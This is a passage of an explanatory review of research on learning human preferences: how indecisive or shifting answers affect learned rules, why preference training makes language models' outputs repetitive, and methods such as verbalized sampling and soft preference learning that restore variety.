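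In their model, the reasons for each option add up to a separate total. A person is indifferent if the sum of the two totals is below a threshold. She is in conflict if the sum reaches that threshold but the difference between the totals, as a fraction of the sum, is below a second threshold. Suppose both thresholds are 0.25. Totals of 0.45 and 0.40 sum to 0.85, and the difference of 0.05 is only about 6% of that, so she is in conflict. Totals of 0.08 and 0.03 sum to only 0.11, so she is indifferent. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model predicts the same chance of choosing the favoured option.

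People do seem to struggle with such choices. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts of an earlier study in which 20 people each talked through three kidney-allocation decisions. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Eighteen of the 20 showed some sign of indecision at least once, and eight showed it on two or more decisions. But the signs included phrases such as "probably" and "I guess", which people also use when they are fairly sure, so these counts may overstate how often people were torn.

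To find out how forced answers affect learning, Flanigan and Si simulated people who judged candidates for a scarce good by five features. They gave the learner the features but not their weights, and had it treat the answers as following the Bradley-Terry model. When the simulated people were undecided, they chose in one of three ways. The table shows how much utility the learned rule lost as a share of the typical amount at stake in a decision, and how much it lost in its worst mistake as a share of the largest amount at stake.

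| How the person settles an undecided case | Average loss | Worst mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Goes by the most important feature that favours one candidate clearly | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

Most decisions were therefore nearly right, although the errors in the learned weights were between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. These errors matter if someone reads the weights as a description of what the person values, or if a rare mistake can kill someone.

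Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people say that they could not decide. After 25 questions at a moderate level of indecision, a learner that used these reports lost 0.03% of the typical amount at stake, while one that discarded undecided answers lost 1.8%. A learner that forced an answer lost 1.2%, even when people never distorted their choices. Reports of indecision help because they show that the reasons on each side nearly balance, which limits the possible weights from both directions. Learning was almost as fast when people could report only that they were undecided, without saying whether they were indifferent or in conflict. Undistorted forced answers worked better only when people were undecided about most questions.

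These results may overstate the benefit of the undecided option. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise, whereas real people might use the option to avoid the effort of choosing. The learner also picked its questions to be as informative as possible, and the benefit could shrink if it asked them at random.

The simulations covered only separable priorities. An undecided option would not distinguish Nadia from Tom, because each has equally good reasons for A and for B on a single occasion, so both would say they could not decide. They would need to be able to answer "it depends on the other occasion", from which the designer would learn that the question was too narrow.

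### Answers that change between sessions

Real people also change their answers to the same question. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, describing each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Their analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and which patient was on the left.

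When people saw the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when each patient was favoured by several features than when nearly all the features favoured the same patient. People who used more features and took longer to decide also changed their answers more. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise, since they are related to how people were thinking.

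The changes also made people's choices harder to predict. For each person, the researchers trained a neural network based on the Bradley-Terry formula and tested it on choices it had not seen. The networks' error rate was, on average, 16 percentage points higher for people who changed both their answers and their apparent way of deciding than for people who changed neither much. For the first group, the networks also tended to become less accurate as time passed after training.

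Some people relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, in which case a system should follow their later answers, or they may have grown tired and taken a short cut, in which case the earlier answers are a better guide. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons as well. Inseparable values could also cause answers to change. A participant who wanted to treat different kinds of patient evenly over a session might answer the same pair differently depending on whom she had favoured so far, and the study's measures would count this as instability.

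### Asking for the priorities first

Flanigan and Si propose priority-aware learning, which begins by asking people to describe in words how the rule should and should not behave. The learner turns each stated priority into a formula that gives every rule a utility, then uses comparisons to estimate the priorities' weights. It can also ask people why they chose as they did, add any new priorities, and reinterpret their earlier answers accordingly. In the example of the two districts, a learner that knew the official cared about proportionality would not mistake her leaning for a simple preference for the north.

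Questions about whole patterns are still necessary when the priorities are known. If Nadia says that she wants the occasions to differ, her answers about single occasions still won't show how much this matters to her. Suppose that A is worth 2 to her, a less attractive option C is worth 1, and any difference between the occasions adds a bonus. "A then A" is then worth 4, and "A then C" is worth 3 plus the bonus. If she chooses "A then C", the bonus must be more than 1, and similar questions with better or worse alternatives would narrow it down. Flanigan and Si agree that perfectly inseparable priorities require richer questions than single-case comparisons, but they leave the design of those questions to future work.

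Flanigan and Si have not tested their proposal on people. In their simulations, they assumed that the learner had every priority from the start and that each one concerned a single known feature. Nobody has yet shown that people can list their priorities well enough, that a program can turn the descriptions into suitable formulas, or that the resulting rules please people more than rules learned from ordinary comparisons. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that translating descriptions into formulas is a weak point. They suggest that the learner keep several versions of a formula and ask further questions when the choice between them would affect a decision.

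They also expect people's most important priorities to come up most readily. This seems reasonable for a wish to save lives or protect one's family, but less so for tacit values. A listener may notice that a playlist has become monotonous, yet never think to mention variety when asked what makes a good song. She might be more likely to mention it if she were asked which of two whole playlists she preferred, and why.

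## How language models lose variety in preference training

Developers who train chatbots on preferences usually ask raters to compare single answers to a request rather than sets of answers. A rater's choice between two jokes doesn't show whether she would want to hear the better one again tomorrow, yet the trained model may tell jokes millions of times. After such training, language models often show mode collapse, meaning that they concentrate on a few outputs even though many others would be equally good. Raters' tastes, the training objective, and the example texts that models learn to imitate before preference training all contribute.

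### How alike are the answers?

Researchers measure output diversity by sending a model the same request many times and comparing the answers. Counting repeated words misses answers that express the same idea in different words, so many researchers use a second network to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Researchers then calculate the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated.

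In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used this measure on requests with no single right answer. They collected about 26,000 such requests from real conversations with chatbots, chose 100, and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report on in detail. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

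A similarity of 0.8 means little without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2, though they now describe this only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary. In Jiang and colleagues' data, they examined pairs of answers that addressed the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% were above 0.8, depending on how the answers were grouped by idea. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all same-request pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase diversity. The models do repeat ideas,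 but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

Sorting answers by content avoids having to interpret a similarity score. Jiang and colleagues asked language models for a metaphor about time and described the answers as forming two groups, one around rivers and one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. They found rivers in 90% of the 2,150 original answers they could obtain, and weaving in only 3%. In 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, rivers appeared in 80%, and the rest mentioned sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and many other things. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

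But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a high share of river metaphors in models' answers might reflect how humans write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of what they received.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) include a small human comparison in *NoveltyBench*. They count two answers as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names does not count. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100. They then asked 20 models for ten answers to each of 1,100 requests, such as to tell a riddle or name an African capital.

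GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. For 100 of the requests, eight of the researchers also wrote answers, which were more varied than those of most models even though all eight worked or studied at one university. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 gave an average of 5.7 different answers, and the largest gave 3.0.

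Different answers are useful only if they are good, so Zhang, Diddee and colleagues also calculated a score out of ten for a user who keeps asking for more. Each new answer counts according to its quality, repeats count for nothing, and later answers count for less because the user has a 20% chance of stopping after each one. A model that told one perfect joke ten times would score 2.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.4. The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers, with 6.7 different answers out of ten, but scored only 2.8 because many of them were poor.

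All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Schaeffer and colleagues' newer set was still repetitive. Answers from the same model to the same request for a metaphor had an average similarity of 0.81. These figures don't show what caused the repetition, because none compares a model with an earlier version of itself.

### Raters' liking for familiar text

One possible cause is typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar-sounding text among answers of equal quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, expected to find it because psychologists have shown that people come to like what they meet often, and that they tend to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. They write the reward that a model learns from raters as

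reward = true quality + α × log(reference probability) + noise

The reference model learned to predict a huge amount of text, so the probability it assigns to an answer roughly measures how typical that answer is. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward. The noise term depends only on the request, so it doesn't favour either answer.

To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that had the same correctness rating, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when they measured typicality with the base version of Llama 3.1, and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the base version of GLM 4.5.

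The effect of α on the trained model follows from the formula for the best policy, in which an output's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward / β). Put the biased reward into this formula, and α × log(reference probability) / β becomes an exponent:

exp(α × log(reference probability) / β) = reference probability^(α/β)

Multiplying this by the reference probability that was already there gives

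optimal probability ∝ reference probability^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on the reference probability raised to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which moves probability towards the answers that were already most common.

Suppose that γ is 3 and that a model has five equally good jokes to choose from, which it originally told 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the time. Cubing these percentages and rescaling them to total 100% gives new rates of 49%, 28%, 15%, 6% and 2%. If two people each ask for a joke, the chance that they get the same one rises from about 23% to 35%.

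The exponent of 3 is only an assumption, because the HelpSteer estimates cannot be used directly in the formula for γ. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the formula would give a γ of 6.7. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured typicality per token (a token is a word or part of one), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the logarithm of that probability is 200 times the average log probability per token, so the matching weight is 200 times smaller and γ is only about 1.03. For a ten-token answer, γ would be about 1.6. This conversion is rough, since it assumes that answers have equal length and that HelpSteer's ratings are on the same scale as the reward in training. Still, it suggests that the bias could matter a lot for slogans and names but little for essays. The HelpSteer test is good evidence that the bias exists, but not that it explains most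 of the collapse.

### Small majorities become near-certainties

Variety can disappear even if raters have no liking for typical text. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider raters who choose answer A over answer B with probability p. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two rewards is log(p / (1 − p)). Training divides this gap by β and takes the exponential, so the best policy produces the answers in the ratio

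A : B = (reference ratio of A to B) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference model produces A and B equally often and raters choose A 60% of the time, the raters' odds are 1.5 to 1. With β at 0.1, the trained model's odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so A makes up 98% of its output. The table lists A's share for other cases.

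| Choices that favour A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

These are the ideal end points of training, which an actual run may not reach. They apply equally to matters on which nobody has a strong opinion, such as the choice between two synonyms, an example from Slocum and colleagues. An exact tie among raters would leave the words in their original proportions. But ties will be rare over thousands of such pairs, and when β is 0.01, a 51% preference for one word is enough to make the other almost disappear.

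The formula uses only p, so it treats a 60% share for one metaphor the same way whether it reflects disagreement, carelessness or a wish for variety. Slocum and colleagues point out that amplification helps when the split comes from random error, because it then works like a majority vote. In the dataset they used, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and researchers attribute much of this to noise. Amplification does harm when the minority choices express something people want.

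Reward models also score some answers above others when no majority of people prefers the higher-scored one. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and another 25 judge each of 500 pairs. Among answers with similar human ratings, the scores from reward models and other automated judges agreed with those ratings much less than they did across the full set. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because chance accounts for more of the differences in ratings when answers are close in quality. But a reward model still has to give each answer a score, and training magnifies an accidental difference in scores just as much as a real one.

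### Pressure from the objective itself

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) argues that the direction of the KL penalty, which many researchers had blamed for the loss of variety, matters less than they thought. Reverse KL, the usual version, heavily penalizes outputs that the reference model would hardly ever produce, but it penalizes dropping common outputs much less. Forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs and heavily penalizes dropping them. According to the paper, the distribution that training aims for depends on the combination of the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty. When the penalty is weak or good answers earn equal rewards, that distribution tends to be concentrated under either direction.

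Equal rewards can be a problem because, under reverse KL, equally rewarded answers keep their original ratio, as soup and curry did in the dinner example. If a reference model produces one correct proof a hundred times as often as another, the ideal trained model will too, because nothing in the objective favours the rarer proof. Where rewards differ slightly, a weak KL penalty amplifies the difference, as in the table above.

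Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, find that the way training proceeds also pushes models towards less variety. In their simplified model, an output's score rises at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage, which is the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. For example, a language model might tell one good joke 30% of the time, another 20% of the time, and bad jokes the other half. If good jokes earn a reward of 1 and bad ones 0, each good joke has an advantage of 0.5. The first joke's score then rises at a rate of 0.15 and the second's at 0.10, so the first becomes even more common relative to the second, although they are equally good. As this happens, the gap between the two rates can grow as well.

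Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective. The example suggests that collapse is slower among equally good outputs, because the advantage of both good jokes shrinks towards zero as the bad jokes disappear. A KL penalty also changes the end point, since the optimum then keeps equally rewarded outputs in their original ratio. But their experiments show that the pressure towards collapse can be strong in practice. When they used a common method to train a system to move around a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, the system concentrated on one region, even with a bonus for exploring. The rewards came from a formula, so the system lost variety with no human preferences involved.

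### Which stage of training loses the variety?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the loss of variety stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers released the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. All versions start from the same base model, which has only learned to continue text. The Think version, built for step-by-step reasoning, and the Instruct version, built for direct answers, then go through three stages: imitating example answers, learning from comparisons by direct preference optimization, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. RL-Zero versions skip the first two stages.

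Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 models on 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, programming, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. They sampled 16 answers to each request and measured diversity as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows how much diversity changed at each training stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

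| Version | Imitating examples | Comparisons | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both three-stage versions, most of the loss in diversity came before training on comparisons. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other language models, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute its steep early loss to this narrow source. Instruct started from Think after its imitation stage, but learned from more varied sources and regained some of the lost diversity. Training on comparisons then accounted for about a third of Instruct's total loss. It reduced Think's diversity only slightly, perhaps because Think had little left by then.

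This suggests that raters' preferences are probably not the only cause of the lost variety, but they may still contribute to it. The comparisons might have removed more variety if they had come before the examples. The models that wrote the examples had also been through preference training, so Think and Instruct may have inherited a loss of variety that preferences helped cause. A GPT model judged some of Instruct's comparisons, so the preference stage does not isolate the effect of human taste. The results also come from one family of models, all of the same moderate size.

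RL-Zero's 93% does not necessarily contradict the claim that reinforcement learning must collapse, because it is an average over many tasks, and training may do little to reduce diversity on tasks it does not reward. RL-Zero kept almost all of its diversity in story writing, for which it received no reward. On a set of school mathematics problems, where right answers were rewarded, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity during the reinforcement-learning stage.

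Some of the variety the models lost was not worth keeping, because it was variety among wrong answers. On a set of short programming tasks, Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38% of the drop in diversity remained when they compared correct programs alone, so most of the loss was among incorrect programs. On instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, 83% of the drop remained, so the models had mostly narrowed the range of their correct answers.

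Stories are a harder case because they have no correct answer. The base model's 16 stories were equivalent to about seven truly dissimilar ones, while those from Think and Instruct were each equivalent to fewer than three. Yet another language model, comparing individual stories, chose the trained models' over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Think's vocabulary also became more varied as its stories became more alike, so a word-based measure would have shown an increase in variety.

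A narrow default would matter less if people could still get other answers by asking. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by training three models to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to, mainly because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to it. Training them on recognition alone restored much of their ability to answer from that side. The one-sided training was deliberately extreme and concerned opinions rather than jokes or stories, so ordinary preference training may do less damage. Still, the result suggests that training can make a model less able to give other answers when asked, as well as less likely to give them by default.

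### Models can also be too varied

Comparing a trained model with its base version assumes that the base version had about the right amount of variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models with people instead. They measure the chance that two independent answers to the same request match or, for longer answers, the average similarity between two answers. They then divide the model's figure by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means the model's answers are more varied than people's.

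Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four models gave answers that varied less than people's, with typical ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. When the models wrote programs, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's programs varied more than people's accepted solutions. The researchers then had the models imitate human answers from the same surveys and programming problems. With enough examples, high ratios fell and low ones rose, ending close to 1 on the surveys and nearer to 1 than before on the programs.

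Imitation therefore does not have to reduce a model's variety, which fits the view that Think's early loss of variety came from the examples it imitated. Skobelev and colleagues do not claim the same for preference training. In many cases, the optimum of such training is more concentrated than the human distribution, and more preference data would only bring the model closer to that optimum.

Their target also isn't quite the variety a user wants, because how much survey answers vary depends on how much people disagree. A reader who asks for ten story ideas may want them to differ more than ten people's first ideas would, while a programmer may want the same style every time, even if other programmers use many styles.

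### Is a liking for the familiar a mistake?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues' equation treats typicality as an error in the ratings, added to an answer's true quality. This is right for a rater who believes a claim because it reads smoothly. Like the shoppers who favoured the right-most stockings, she is influenced by something she would probably not accept as a reason. But a familiar phrase can also be easier to understand, and preferring it for that reason is not a mistake.

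The HelpSteer test cannot separate these cases. The paired answers had the same correctness rating, but the more typical one may often have been clearer or better organised. To learn more, researchers could tell raters about the pattern in their choices and see which choices they want to change.

A preference for familiar answers, even a sound one, concerns one answer at a time. A reader may prefer a river metaphor to a glacier metaphor whenever she compares the two, and still want the glacier somewhere in a list of ten. Her comparisons are accurate, but training uses them to set how often the model produces each metaphor, which nobody asked her about. Comparisons of single metaphors can miss her wish for a mixed list because it is an inseparable value, meaning that how much she wants one metaphor depends on which others are in the list.

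Removing typicality bias from the ratings would therefore not be enough to restore variety. In the five-joke example with α at zero, suppose raters have a mild but genuine preference for the rarest joke, choosing it over each of the others 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, its share of the output rises from 10% to 86%. The model then repeats that joke even more often than it repeated the most familiar one when the ratings were biased.

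## Attempts to restore variety in generated text and images

Researchers have tried to restore variety by changing the prompt, the training objective, the pairs of answers a model learns from, and the question they ask human raters. With each approach, someone still has to decide how much variety to aim for, because a list of story ideas can be too scattered as well as too repetitive.

### Asking for several answers at once

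Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who measured raters' liking for familiar text, suggest a remedy that needs no retraining, which they call verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke.

Their explanation starts from a model that has collapsed completely and gives only the most typical reply to any request. If thirty people each ask it for a joke, they all get the same one. But the most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a list of five different jokes, because lists of jokes rarely repeat one. When the request also mentions probabilities, the most typical reply should resemble the range of jokes in the text the model originally learned from, with common jokes marked as more likely. So even a model that gives only its most typical reply can produce some variety.

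A test with US states supports this account. Direct requests to name a state kept producing answers such as California and Texas. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution instead, its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text. The method aims to restore the proportions of the training text, but a user may want more or less variety than that.

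Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 answers to each prompt. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity of the answers' embeddings. Verbalized sampling and its variants raised it to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of direct requests. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), with these average results:

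| Task | One answer per request | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The 25.7% improvement in human evaluation scores given in the paper's summary applies only to poems. Ratings rose by about 12% for stories and 64% for jokes, and they measure how different the outputs were, not their quality. A plain list without probabilities produced more than 90% of the improvement for jokes, while almost all of the improvement for stories came from adding the probabilities.

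To measure how much of the lost variety verbalized sampling restored, the researchers used Tulu 3, a family of models with a released copy from each training stage. On poems, the base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after the model had imitated example answers and to 10.8% (23.8% of the base level) after it had learned from comparisons. As in Olmo 3, imitation caused a larger loss than comparisons did. Verbalized sampling kept the score at around 30% (66.8% of the base level). This result comes from one model on one task.

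The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade the quality of the texts. Asking for five answers at once lowered the grades, though less for larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Having the model reason first, or continue with five more answers in the same conversation, improved larger models' grades. On 40 simple questions with many correct answers, such as naming a state, nearly all the answers remained correct.

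The user controls the variety by choosing how many answers to request, or by asking only for answers with a probability below some limit. Lower limits produced more diverse answers. This helps users who know they want variety, but it does not teach the model when they want it. The model can avoid repeating a joke within one reply because the earlier jokes are in its context, but other users' conversations are not, so two users may still get the same five jokes.

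### Splitting the penalty in two

Slocum and colleagues change the objective that developers maximise in training. Their method, soft preference learning, relies on the fact that the KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL(policy ‖ reference model) = cross-entropy − entropy

Entropy is the average of −log(policy's probability) over the policy's outputs, and it is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. Cross-entropy is the average of −log(reference model's probability) over the same outputs, and it is high when the policy produces outputs that the reference model rarely produces. Ordinary training weights both terms by β, so a developer who lowers β to let the policy move further from the reference model also lowers the reward for variety.

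Soft preference learning gives entropy its own weight, α:

expected reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the total. This means that the following quantity must be the same for every output:

reward + β × log(reference probability) − α × log(optimal probability)

Solving for the optimal probability gives

optimal probability ∝ reference probability^(β/α) × exp(reward / α)

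If α equals β, this is the usual formula. For two answers, with raters choosing A over B with probability p, it becomes

A : B = (reference ratio of A to B)^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

When α is 1, the formula no longer raises the raters' odds to a high power. If the reference model produces both answers equally often and 60% of choices favour answer A, A makes up 60% of the output. Ordinary training with β at 1 would give the same result in this case, but it would preserve any imbalance in the reference model. The table shows A's share of the output for a 60% majority.

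| Reference ratio of A to B | α = β = 0.1 | α = β = 1 | α = 1, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 98% | 60% | 60% |
| 9 to 1 | 99.8% | 93% | 65% |
| 1 to 9 | 87% | 14% | 55% |

With separate weights, A's share stays fairly close to 60% even when the reference model strongly favoured one answer. It is exactly 60% only if the reference model was neutral or β is zero.

A high α also makes bad answers more common. Suppose one answer earns two points less reward than another, and the reference model produced them equally often. With α at 0.1, the worse answer appears about twice for every billion times the better one does. With α at 1, it appears 14% as often. A language model can also produce many more bad answers than good ones.

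In experiments with a small Mistral model, Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell as α rose, and that values between β and 1 worked best. They compared their method, soft preference learning, with raising the temperature, which makes a finished model choose less likely words more often. At a temperature of 1.4, one story about a doctor broke down into fragments of computer code. Soft preference learning acts on the probability of whole answers, so the most likely answer remains the most likely, and the method rarely produced nonsense. It gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than temperature alone on all nine combinations of three diversity measures and three quality measures. The diversity scores came from embeddings and a GPT-4o mini judge, so they do not show whether people noticed or liked the difference.

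Variety also helped on hard mathematics problems when a model had many attempts and needed only one to succeed. On the hardest school problems, a model trained with the new method matched in 84 attempts what an ordinarily trained model achieved in 128. Ordinary training did better on easy and medium problems, where the model's most common approach usually works.

The developer chooses α. The natural target, α = 1, reproduces how raters' choices were split, not how much variety one person wants. Nadia wants two occasions to differ and Tom wants them to match, but both choose A half the time when asked about a single occasion. A model that copies this split and samples independently each time will give each of them different options on half of all pairs of occasions, so each would be satisfied half the time.

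### Training on unusual good answers

A developer can keep the usual objective but change which pairs of answers the model learns from. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to the same request and score each with a reward model. They then form a pool of good answers and a pool of poor ones, and train the model to prefer the most unusual good answer to the least unusual poor one. Ordinarily, the model would learn to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

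A setting called ρ determines the size of the pools. Suppose the scores for a set of jokes run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%. Jokes that score at least 7 count as good, and those that score at most 3 count as poor. If the top joke is one the model tells constantly and a rare joke scores 8, the rare joke becomes the preferred example. The rejected example is the poor joke that the model tells most often. When ρ is zero, the method compares only the best joke with the worst.

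The developer also chooses how to measure how unusual an answer is. Lanchantin and colleagues tried using the model's own probability for the answer, how often its words appeared in the other answers, and another language model's judgment. The resulting pairs are artificial, since no rater said they preferred the rare joke to the common bad one.

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. It named more than a tenth of them Astrid. In 10,000 outputs, the number of distinct values averaged 24% of the number of correctly formatted answers. Ordinary preference training on freshly sampled answers cut this to 8.5%, while the new method raised it to 54.1% without lowering the reward model's average score. The researchers' summary reports the difference of 45.6 percentage points between the two methods as a gain of 45.6%.

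The method reduced quality more in a second experiment, where the model listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The next table shows the number of distinct words in 16 such lists (at most 80) and how often a reward model scored the trained model's list higher than the original model's.

| Training | Distinct words | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | |
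| Ordinary pairs | 31.1 | 84% |
| Unusual pairs, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84% |
| Unusual pairs, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 76% |
| Unusual pairs, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 68% |
| Unusual pairs, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 40% |

A small increase in variety did not reduce quality here, but larger increases did. The headline 74.6% increase in story diversity compares the 54.3 words at ρ = 30% with the 31.1 from ordinary training. When Lanchantin and colleagues had the original Llama model write full one-paragraph stories from these lists, the number of distinct words increased by only 15%. Olmo 3's stories also showed that different words don't guarantee different plots. For the title "The Eyes of the World", ordinary training put "witness" in 11 of 16 lists, while the new method produced words such as "perspicacious" and "ennui". One of the resulting stories contained the phrase "luminesce interventions". A reward model's score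 may not reflect how readers would feel about such prose.

Newer methods put variety into the reward itself. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, train small Qwen models to play characters in conversation. The model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and an automated judge compares them in pairs. It sees each pair twice with the order swapped, and the training ignores pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. A reply's total reward is

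preference reward + λ × diversity reward

where the diversity reward depends on how far the reply's embedding lies from the average of its subgroup. Cao and colleagues report that the trained model's replies fell into 30% more clusters on average than those from a standard method.

This reward depends on the other replies, so the same reply can receive a higher reward in one group than in another. This makes it closer to a value about a whole set than a fixed score for each reply would be. But the formula rescales the distances so that the most unusual reply in a subgroup gets 1 and the least unusual gets 0. A subgroup with distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gets the same diversity rewards as one with distances of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, if both pass a minimum threshold. The rule favours replies that stand out but does not measure whether the group is as varied as a user would like. The developer sets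 both λ and the threshold.

### Learning what counts as different

All these methods need some measure of difference, and a developer may choose the wrong one. For example, two pictures of a bear can differ in thousands of pixels and still look the same to a person. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed learning the measure from people. They see three items and say whether the second or the third is more like the first. They don't have to name the features they are using, so the question suits judgments that are hard to put into words.

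The system describes each item with a list of numbers and learns to compress the list into two, which serve as coordinates on a map. If the person says that item 2 is more like item 1 than item 3 is, training reduces

max(0, m + distance(1, 2) − distance(1, 3))

where m is a margin. With m at 0.5 and distances of 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.4. It reaches zero once item 3 is at least 0.5 farther from item 1 than item 2 is. After many such judgments, items that people find similar lie close together.

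A search algorithm then divides the map into a grid and looks for the best item for each cell. It makes small random changes to the items it has, scores the results, and keeps a new item if it scores higher than the one already in its cell. The search can therefore keep a good picture of a distant bear even if a close-up scores higher. As the search finds better items, the system collects new similarity judgments and redraws the map.

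Ding and colleagues first tested this on a simulated robot arm, where the right measure of difference was the position of the arm's tip. A program that knew the position supplied 1,000 similarity judgments in place of people. Over the whole search, the method found arm settings for 77% of the cells on the true map, compared with 80% for a search that used the true positions and 63% for the best method without feedback. But the final collection covered only 60% of the true map, because the learned map did not match it exactly and the search discarded some useful settings.

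Stable Diffusion, an image model, generated the pictures. The similarity judgments came from a network trained on people's judgments of about 20,000 sets of three images. For the prompt "an image of a bear in a national park", one direction on the learned map ran from large bears to small ones and another from rocky landscapes to green ones, although nobody had instructed the system to vary size or scenery.

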